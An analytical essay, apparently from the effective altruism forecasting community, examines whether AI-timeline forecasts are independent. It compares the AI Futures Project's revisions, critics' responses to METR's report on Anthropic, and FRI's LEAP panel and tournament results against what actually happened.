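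To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and compared the last Metaculus community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers (correlation 0.20). But the models' answers were partly right, and people were also learning the truth from the news. After Spiro adjusted for movement towards the actual outcome, the forecasts had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

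The study could easily have missed a real influence. If the true effect were the size Spiro observed, a study like this would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7% away from the models' answers to 7.3% towards them, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions. An effect was also hard to find because people had had ChatGPT for only about two months by the later date, and the answers Spiro used came from newer models that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. All three models are now old, and their accuracy and correlation may not hold for current models.

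Spiro's last analysis suggests that the models may have learned their biases from human writing, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of yes on largely the same kinds of question as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. On technology questions, both overestimated it by 25 percentage points. If the models did learn these biases from people, a forecaster who asks one for an outside view may get a version of what colleagues already think. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, and people began to underestimate the chance of yes on technology questions. That reversal could be due to chance, since there were only 16 technology questions before the launch and eight after it.

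## Disagreements among forecasters from the same community

In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject compared their forecasts of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. They differed this much even though Open Philanthropy was Epoch's main funder.

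A tenfold difference between forecasters from this community is good evidence that they don't simply repeat a shared view. It is weaker evidence about whether their errors are correlated, which depends on what they disagreed about and whether they later changed their minds separately or together.

### What a high test score is worth

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil could agree about every AI test score for the next five years and still predict dates for AGI that are decades apart. Lifland developed an argument called "benchmarks and gaps" with Nikola Jurkovic, now at METR. The forecaster first estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) made up of AI research tasks. The forecaster then lists what a real research job demands that the test leaves out, such as handling a huge codebase or working for weeks without feedback, and adds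 the time that developers will need to close these gaps.

Erdil has a different view of what the tests leave out. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which a forum user posted without having heard the recording, Erdil thinks agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals in the world over a long time) is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. If Erdil is right, a high score mostly shows that AI is good at problems that fit into a test.

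Suppose Lifland and Erdil both expect AI to reach the top score in 2027. Lifland might allow four years for the gaps and arrive at 2031, which was Lifland's actual median for AGI in April 2025. Erdil might allow 30 years and arrive at 2057. If AI reaches the top score on time, neither has reason to change their mind, because both predicted it. If it does so a year late, both forecasts move a year later and stay 26 years apart.

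Tests of judgement bear more directly on the dispute. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some open-ended tasks to its evaluations in November 2026. Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work, especially where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Erdil could take this as a sign of the harder problem, while Lifland could call it one more gap that developers will close. The speed of improvement would be better evidence than the present scores. If models become good at these tasks within a year or two, as they did at coding, Erdil's position will be much harder to defend.

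This dispute is stronger evidence of independence than a disagreement about the settings of one model. If benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, Lifland has probably allowed too little time to close the gaps that remain after AI does well on benchmarks. Erdil would not share that error, because he already assumes in his forecast that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

In the same podcast, Erdil also disagreed with Matthew Barnett, a close colleague with whom he later co-founded Mechanize. Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Both assumed that AGI would arrive, though, so they will both be wrong if it doesn't.

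### Critics of *AI 2027* and its successors

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invited people to argue with their scenario and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Some of the most detailed criticism came from readers on the community's own forums. The blogger titotal complained that the scenario's timelines model had little empirical support, and sent the critique to Lifland to check for factual errors. Lifland disagreed with much of it but accepted some points and promised changes.

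Much of that argument concerned superexponential growth, in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the horizon must double ten times and the next doubling takes five months, the total at a constant pace is 50 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about 33 months. At that rate, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 50 months, so the model would produce an early date however high the threshold for AGI. Titotal thought nothing in the data justified assuming superexponential growth. Lifland and colleagues later conceded that people strongly disagree about the assumption and that it can lead to vastly different predictions.

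In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Insiders can evidently find mistakes large enough to change a forecast.

Another complaint was that events in the scenario happened sooner than its authors expected. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that their median had moved to 2028 before publication, but too late to rewrite the scenario around the new date. A footnote on the front page did disclose that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a more prominent note that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year. A median can easily be later than the mode, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

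The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, which relies heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, drew objections within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026) first published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then disagreed with the forecast more strongly than Mowshowitz had in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*.

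Tadepalli's main objection resembles Erdil's. METR's report is about automating AI research, and people with long timelines already doubted that this would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else, since such broadly capable AI might need data from other fields that is slow to collect. The report has no evidence on whether automating AI research would quickly lead to such AI, so it shouldn't change the doubters' minds.

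Tadepalli also thought that AI contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR supposed. The 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came from emoji reactions in informal polls. Tadepalli's explainer had assumed a sevenfold speed-up, which now seemed far too high because it implied that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. This follows if the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, since making everyone seven times as fast is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people.

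OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same assumption, this implies a speed-up of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3 times. The speed-up over having no AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 was itself useful. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be above 1.3, but not by much.

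Tadepalli suggests that if AI explains less of the acceleration, the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments may explain more of it. A company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 on its own.

Tom Davidson, whose toy model the AI Futures Project used, drew a different conclusion from the same report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasoned that extra research labour had already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson concluded that this ruled out the strongest claims that such shortages would stop AI from speeding up its own development, but allowed that a shortage could still occur later. If Tadepalli is right that computing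 power for experiments also grew faster, labour did not produce the speed-up alone and Davidson's inference is much weaker. Davidson took the report as strong evidence that AI research would soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Davidson, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to infer, but they are all drawing on the same report. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is too high, all three will have set their dates too early, by different amounts.

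### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Newspapers have often misreported the AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had exaggerated the change by comparing its old modal year with the output of a newer model at median settings. Comparing dates for different milestones is also misleading. The project's AGI forecasts refer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are earlier milestones.

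| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 (after the December 2025 model) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 (Q1 update) | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 (after the December 2025 model) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 (Q1 update) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
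| Automated Coder | August 2026 (Q2.5 update) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 (Q2.5 update) | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 (Q3.5 update) | 2027 | 2027 |

All these dates are medians except the November entries, which mean only that the forecaster thinks 2027 is likely. The November update gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

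The December 2025 model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the model that accompanied *AI 2027*. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, and his own forecast moved less. It went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder, which is a slightly easier milestone.

### Revising together

Kokotajlo and Lifland have never had the same median date for TED-AI, but their medians have recently moved in the same direction. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. By April 2026, both had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Lifland's median was three years later than Kokotajlo's in April 2025 and four years later in April 2026.

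Although nobody can calculate either person's error yet, anyone can calculate how much it changed, since the true date is the same before and after a revision:

change in error = (new forecast − true date) − (old forecast − true date) = new forecast − old forecast

Both signed errors therefore fell by about a year and a half in early 2026, whatever the true date turns out to be. Two people whose forecasts stay four years apart can have errors that rise and fall together, so a wide spread of dates is poor evidence of independence. This example covers only one question, though, and the effective number of forecasters depends on correlation across many questions.

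Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates partly because they came to think METR's time horizon was doubling faster. In January both put the doubling time at five and a half months. By April, as AI Futures Project explained, Kokotajlo put it at four months and Lifland at four and a half. If ten more doublings were needed, this change alone would make Kokotajlo's date 15 months earlier and Lifland's ten months earlier. Kokotajlo separately lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

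The fact that both forecasters revised their forecasts is not, by itself, evidence of groupthink. New models had appeared and coding agents had become much more useful, which could explain both revisions, and the forecasters were right to respond to these changes. Two meteorologists who never speak will both change their forecasts when a storm changes course. Their earlier forecasts shared an error because neither knew the storm would turn, and a forecaster who had never met either of them would have made the same error.

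The trouble is that proper updating can also make people's remaining errors more alike. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2029, with a standard deviation of two years, and Ben expects it in 2033, with a standard deviation of six. A report then appears that points to mid-2027, and both correctly judge that its errors have a standard deviation of a year and a half. If all these uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes's rule gives the report a weight of

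variance of the old forecast / (variance of the old forecast + variance of the report)

The report's weight is 4/6.25, or 64%, for Ana and 36/38.25, or 94%, for Ben. Their forecasts were four years apart, and now both are close to the start of 2028, within a few months of each other. Neither forecaster copied the other or made a mistake. They agree mostly because both used the same report, so an error in it affects both forecasts. If a flaw made the report's date five years too early, Ana's new forecast would be 3.2 years too early and Ben's would be 4.7 years too early.

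Something like this seems to have happened among the AI Futures Project's forecasters in November 2026. Three months earlier, they had agreed about how soon an Automated Coder might arrive but not about how late. Each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by some point in the first half of 2027, but the date by which they gave it a 90% chance was April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. After METR's report, all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland, who had been the least certain, went from a median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder to 2027 for a harder milestone. An uncertain person should respond to strong evidence this way, but if the evidence is misleading, the earlier disagreement gives readers little protection.

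### What changed their minds

The two forecasters' histories help to separate the effect of evidence from that of the people around them. Kokotajlo, whose earliest recorded forecast, from 2018, implies a median of about 2070, began following AI around 2013. Lifland began thinking about AGI in 2018 and still had a median of 2060 in 2021, partly because Lifland assumed that people in AI safety were selected for short timelines. Both acquired short timelines after they had started, so neither seems to have entered the field because AGI looked imminent. Selection may still explain other people's short timelines.

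In 2021 their medians were 31 years apart. The gap was 11 years in January 2024, when work on the scenario *AI 2027* began, and three years when they published it. So most of the convergence came before they worked on the scenario together, and it came almost entirely from changes in Lifland's forecast. In 2022 Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating AI's progress on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. GPT-4 probably contributed to his later move to 2038.

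Lifland's forecast moved from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024. Lifland attributes this at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines" and no longer remembers the other reasons. Spending time with these people may have exposed Lifland to better arguments or, more worryingly, just made shorter timelines feel familiar.

Forecasters in the group sometimes persuaded each other to adopt later dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Kokotajlo suspected that the argument was convincing partly because progress from simply training bigger models had slowed. That August, Kokotajlo gave a date of late 2029 after talking to Greenblatt, who had reviewed progress in 2025 and found it somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps.

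Revisions in both directions count against the idea that the group has a fixed belief in imminent AGI. People who needed AGI to be close would be unlikely to publish later dates throughout 2025, especially when newspapers were ready to treat each one as a retreat. Kokotajlo and Lifland also had an ordinary reason to revise their dates, since events were running behind their scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%.

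Tadepalli nevertheless called people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". The AI Futures Project's record over two years doesn't clearly fit that description, but it doesn't rule it out, because the news in 2025 and 2026 was not equally strong. A fairer test would be whether forecasters respond as much to comparable evidence of slower progress. Tadepalli's possible example of such evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models without any sign of an acceleration like the one METR described at Anthropic.

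Mowshowitz instead complained that many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months and people should not have needed METR to confirm it. If forecasters updated promptly, the direction of one revision would be little help in predicting the direction of the next. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times by November. Six tosses of a fair coin would switch between heads and tails no more than once about 19% of the time, so this pattern is at most weak evidence of slow updating.

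Some errors would not show up in the revisions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the community's good record on AI capabilities to "taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning that its members extrapolated steady exponential trends even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks their record on politics, economics and culture is worse, and that these will increasingly determine what happens. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies delay development by three years, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates will both be three years too early for anyone who read them as unconditional predictions.

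## What panels recruited from other fields predict

People outside the debate between Kokotajlo, Lifland and their critics mostly expect AGI much later than Kokotajlo or Lifland does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has recorded such people's views since June 2025 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years with roughly monthly surveys. *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel's make-up.

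| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy researchers | 119 | Staff of think tanks such as Brookings and RAND |
| Superforecasters | 60 | People with accurate records in geopolitical tournaments |
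| General public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier research, weighted to match the US population |

The panel overlaps somewhat with effective altruism. Policy researchers make up about a third of the experts, and the organisations with the most members on the panel include Epoch AI, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They also include AI Now, an institute critical of the AI industry.

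LEAP has found little sign that economists doubt AI or that employees of AI companies oversell it, despite their reputations for doing so. FRI compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast that clearly concerned AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone should produce about 20. The test could easily have missed small differences, though. If the answers in two groups of 70 people each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap between their averages has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the test would usually miss a true gap of five points.

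Individual experts disagree a great deal. FRI asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less. Profession evidently doesn't help much in predicting where in that range someone will fall. Superforecasters mostly agree with the experts but tend to expect less progress where they differ. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

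### AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century

FRI put a question about AGI to the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
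2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, and a year of 2047.

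These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than ordinary medians would be. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%), and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI meets the two conditions above | 2050, if before 2100 |
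| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | The same | About mid-2033 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

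Kokotajlo's and Lifland's milestone mostly requires more ability than LEAP's, since AI must match top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. (In a footnote, FRI describes its own threshold as outperforming top human performance, which is closer to theirs.) Based on ability alone, their dates should if anything be later than LEAP's. LEAP's other requirements could delay its date by a few years. Suppose a company keeps its best system to itself for a year, and professors then take three more years to accept that it is AGI. That would account for four of the 17 years between Lifland's median and the LEAP experts', so most of the gap seems to be a real disagreement.

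The AI safety leaders' milestone is also similar enough to LEAP's AGI for a rough comparison, although it includes physical work and LEAP's doesn't. Even the leaders' latest date, 2045, is earlier than 2050. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is too early a milestone to compare with LEAP's AGI.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is harder to compare with LEAP. The researchers' date was three years earlier than LEAP's, even though their milestone was more demanding because it included physical tasks, and they answered before more than two years of rapid progress. But the two surveys had different respondents and different wording, and differences in wording changed the date by 69 years within the 2023 survey. The three-year difference is therefore no reason to think that experts have become more sceptical.

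The outsiders' later dates are not obviously more accurate. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd, and by May 2026 a new model had nearly reached the time horizon that LEAP's median expert expected for December. With one group's date at 2033 and the other's at 2050, at least one group will be wrong by many years, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

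### Changes of mind since 2025

If evidence explains the community's short timelines, outsiders who follow the same events should gradually move towards those timelines. LEAP can test this because many of the same people answer it repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

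Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The share of experts who rated level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The second time, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% probability, level 9 a 24% probability and level 10 an 11% probability.

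The direction fits the evidence explanation, but the movement was small. About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. A person can also raise their estimate of AI's impact without expecting AGI any sooner. It would be more informative to repeat the AGI question after METR's November report on Anthropic, which led all the AI Futures Project's forecasters to predict 2027. If the outsiders read that report and still say 2050, the groups probably differ in how they interpret such evidence, not in how closely they follow the news.

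### If AI advances as fast as the community expects

In two later waves, FRI asked for forecasts that assume a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. In its "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. This is about as fast as Kokotajlo expects, so the answers give some idea of what outsiders would believe about AI's effects if they accepted the community's dates.

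The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The AI safety leaders' median was 25%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by the same date. The difference between these figures isn't meaningful, because humanity could be disempowered without any deaths, and a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without threatening the rest with extinction. Still, it looks as if expecting faster AI progress would not by itself make LEAP's experts as worried as the safety leaders.

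Superforecasters consider smaller AI disasters likely, somewhat more so than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

The panel also expects AI's benefits to be large but within the range of ordinary experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The panel expects annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to 500,000 by 2050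 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. It thinks life satisfaction would hardly change.

### What economists disagree about

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a separate set of people between October 2025 and February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy both overall and in each scenario.

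Forecasts varied much less between groups than within them. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. But the middle half of economists gave slow progress a chance of between 17% and 60%, and the range for AI experts was almost exactly the same. In every group, the median forecast for annual economic growth in 2025–2029 was 2.4% or 2.5%. The groups differed most in their growth forecasts for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, with economists expecting 3.5%, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. None of these figures is close to the 30% a year that Davidson discussed as a possibility in 2021.

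To find the source of the disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions within each group, and divided the variance of each pool into four parts. Two parts come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur and what growth will be if it does. The other two come from disagreement between forecasters about the same things. Because they pooled each group separately, the analysis covers disagreement among economists, for example, but not between economists and superforecasters.

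Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table compares this pair with the real economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030.

| Source of variance | Invented pair | Economists |
|---|---|---|
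| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% |

Among the economists, disagreement about economic growth within a given scenario produced over 50 times as much variance in their forecasts as disagreement about the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

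The result is easy to misread as agreement about AI's pace. In this method, the variance that comes from disagreement about pace is

(growth with rapid AI − growth without it)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid AI

Weighted by the probabilities A and B give, expected growth is 7.6% with rapid AI and 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 points. Their probabilities of rapid AI, 0.4 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.0225. Multiplying that variance by the square of the gap gives about 0.65, the contribution from their disagreement about pace. If rapid AI raised growth by only one point, the same disagreement would contribute 0.0225, or 1/29 as much. The real economists expect a similarly small effect. Their median forecast for growth up to 2030 is 3.3% with rapid progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 2.0% with slow progress.

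Economists can disagree widely about how fast AI will improve without this affecting their growth forecasts much, because they don't think growth depends much on the pace of AI progress. The same disagreement would matter a great deal to someone who expects rapid AI to push growth to 30%. So the finding depends on the panel's belief about growth, which is also what most separates the panel from people who expect an intelligence explosion.

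The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. This probably makes little difference, since their median growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues concede that each scenario also combines progress in research, coding and robotics, so two people who imagine different kinds of "rapid" AI would seem to disagree about economics when they disagree about technology. The researchers think this effect is small because most respondents who departed from the descriptions made the same change, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

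Forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for a larger share of the variation in this study than in LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI attributed about half the variation in experts' forecasts to uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. In both studies, the median forecasts give a false impression of confidence. An economist and a superforecaster who both say 2.5% may each think that 1% and 4% are quite possible.

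Agreement between professions may also come partly from the survey itself. The forecasting page prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have kept their forecasts too close to it. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and all the groups forecast 2.4% or 2.5%. If seeing this data lowered everyone's forecasts, economists, engineers and superforecasters would share an error that didn't come from having the same friends or funders, and recruiting from another profession would not remove it.

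### A share of votes reported as a probability

FRI asked LEAP panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid AI progress scenarios, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. When FRI published its first LEAP results, it reported this predicted share of votes as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030.

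Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The panelist expects 80% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 15% to vote for it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

Anyone who reported this 21.5% answer as a probability would more than double the panelist's actual belief of 10%. The answers also understate how much panelists disagree. Another panelist who gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and has the same expectations about the votes, would answer 54%, so a 50-point difference in belief shows up as a difference of only 32.5 points.

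Users of the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and titotal discussed it with FRI. FRI then corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also agreed to clarify that a scenario only has to be the best match of the three, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that everything in the description has come true. Some panelists may still have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, which the correction can't fix.

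FRI asked about votes because nobody will be able to say objectively in 2030 which scenario occurred, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on what panelists will think, but it avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The answer is a probability, but of that agreement rather than of AGI itself. Karger and colleagues likewise asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match.

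### One institute behind several panels

FRI had a large part in both LEAP and the study by Karger and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent checks on the community. Open Philanthropy, FRI's main backer, also funded the economic study. There is no sign that the funder got the answers it wanted, since the experts' dates are far later than those of many people it supports. FRI's role is a greater concern because both projects use much the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. If people misunderstand the descriptions, their answers will be misleading in both.

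The panels may also share members. Karger and colleagues recruited superforecasters through contacts from earlier work, so when superforecasters give similar answers in several FRI studies, some of those answers may come from the same people. The experts came from much wider lists, but few took part. The researchers contacted 4,866 and kept the answers of 121, about one in 40. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and continent made little difference to the results, but such adjustments cannot correct for any special interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on it.

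METR and FRI also ran a pilot study on the effects of faster AI research, with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. Groups this small can reveal only large differences. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 9.5 points, so the averages would have to differ by about 19 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

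FRI also writes the summaries from which most readers learn what its panels think. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that FRI's post about the fifth wave left out nuance from the full report. That wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment's business depends on human superforecasters, so it has an interest in disputing forecasts that AI will overtake them, but readers can check the complaint against the panelists' written reasons in the full report.

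## How forecasts compared with what happened

It is too early to know whether LEAP's experts or the AI Futures Project will be closer to the truth about AGI, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked. Comparing them with what happened can show whether people linked to effective altruism make mistakes that other forecasters avoid. If superforecasters, machine learning researchers and effective altruists all missed in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something that surprised everybody than a worldview particular to effective altruists.

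Many of these forecasts were about test scores. A negative signed error on a test score means the forecaster expected too little progress, whereas on a date it means the forecaster expected too much.

### A tournament on the eve of ChatGPT

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other FRI pages swap the two numbers, but the difference is too small to matter here. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

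By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems in mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
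| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters missed by more. The experts expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo, but it won one in July 2025.

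If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four results independent, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 times. With the experts' probabilities, it would be about once in 500. But the results weren't independent, because they all depended on the same improvement in language models. Anyone who misjudged how fast those models would improve was bound to get several forecasts wrong. The four results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about each group than to four.

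The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. They may have forecast AI better partly because they were optimistic about technology, and not only because they knew more.

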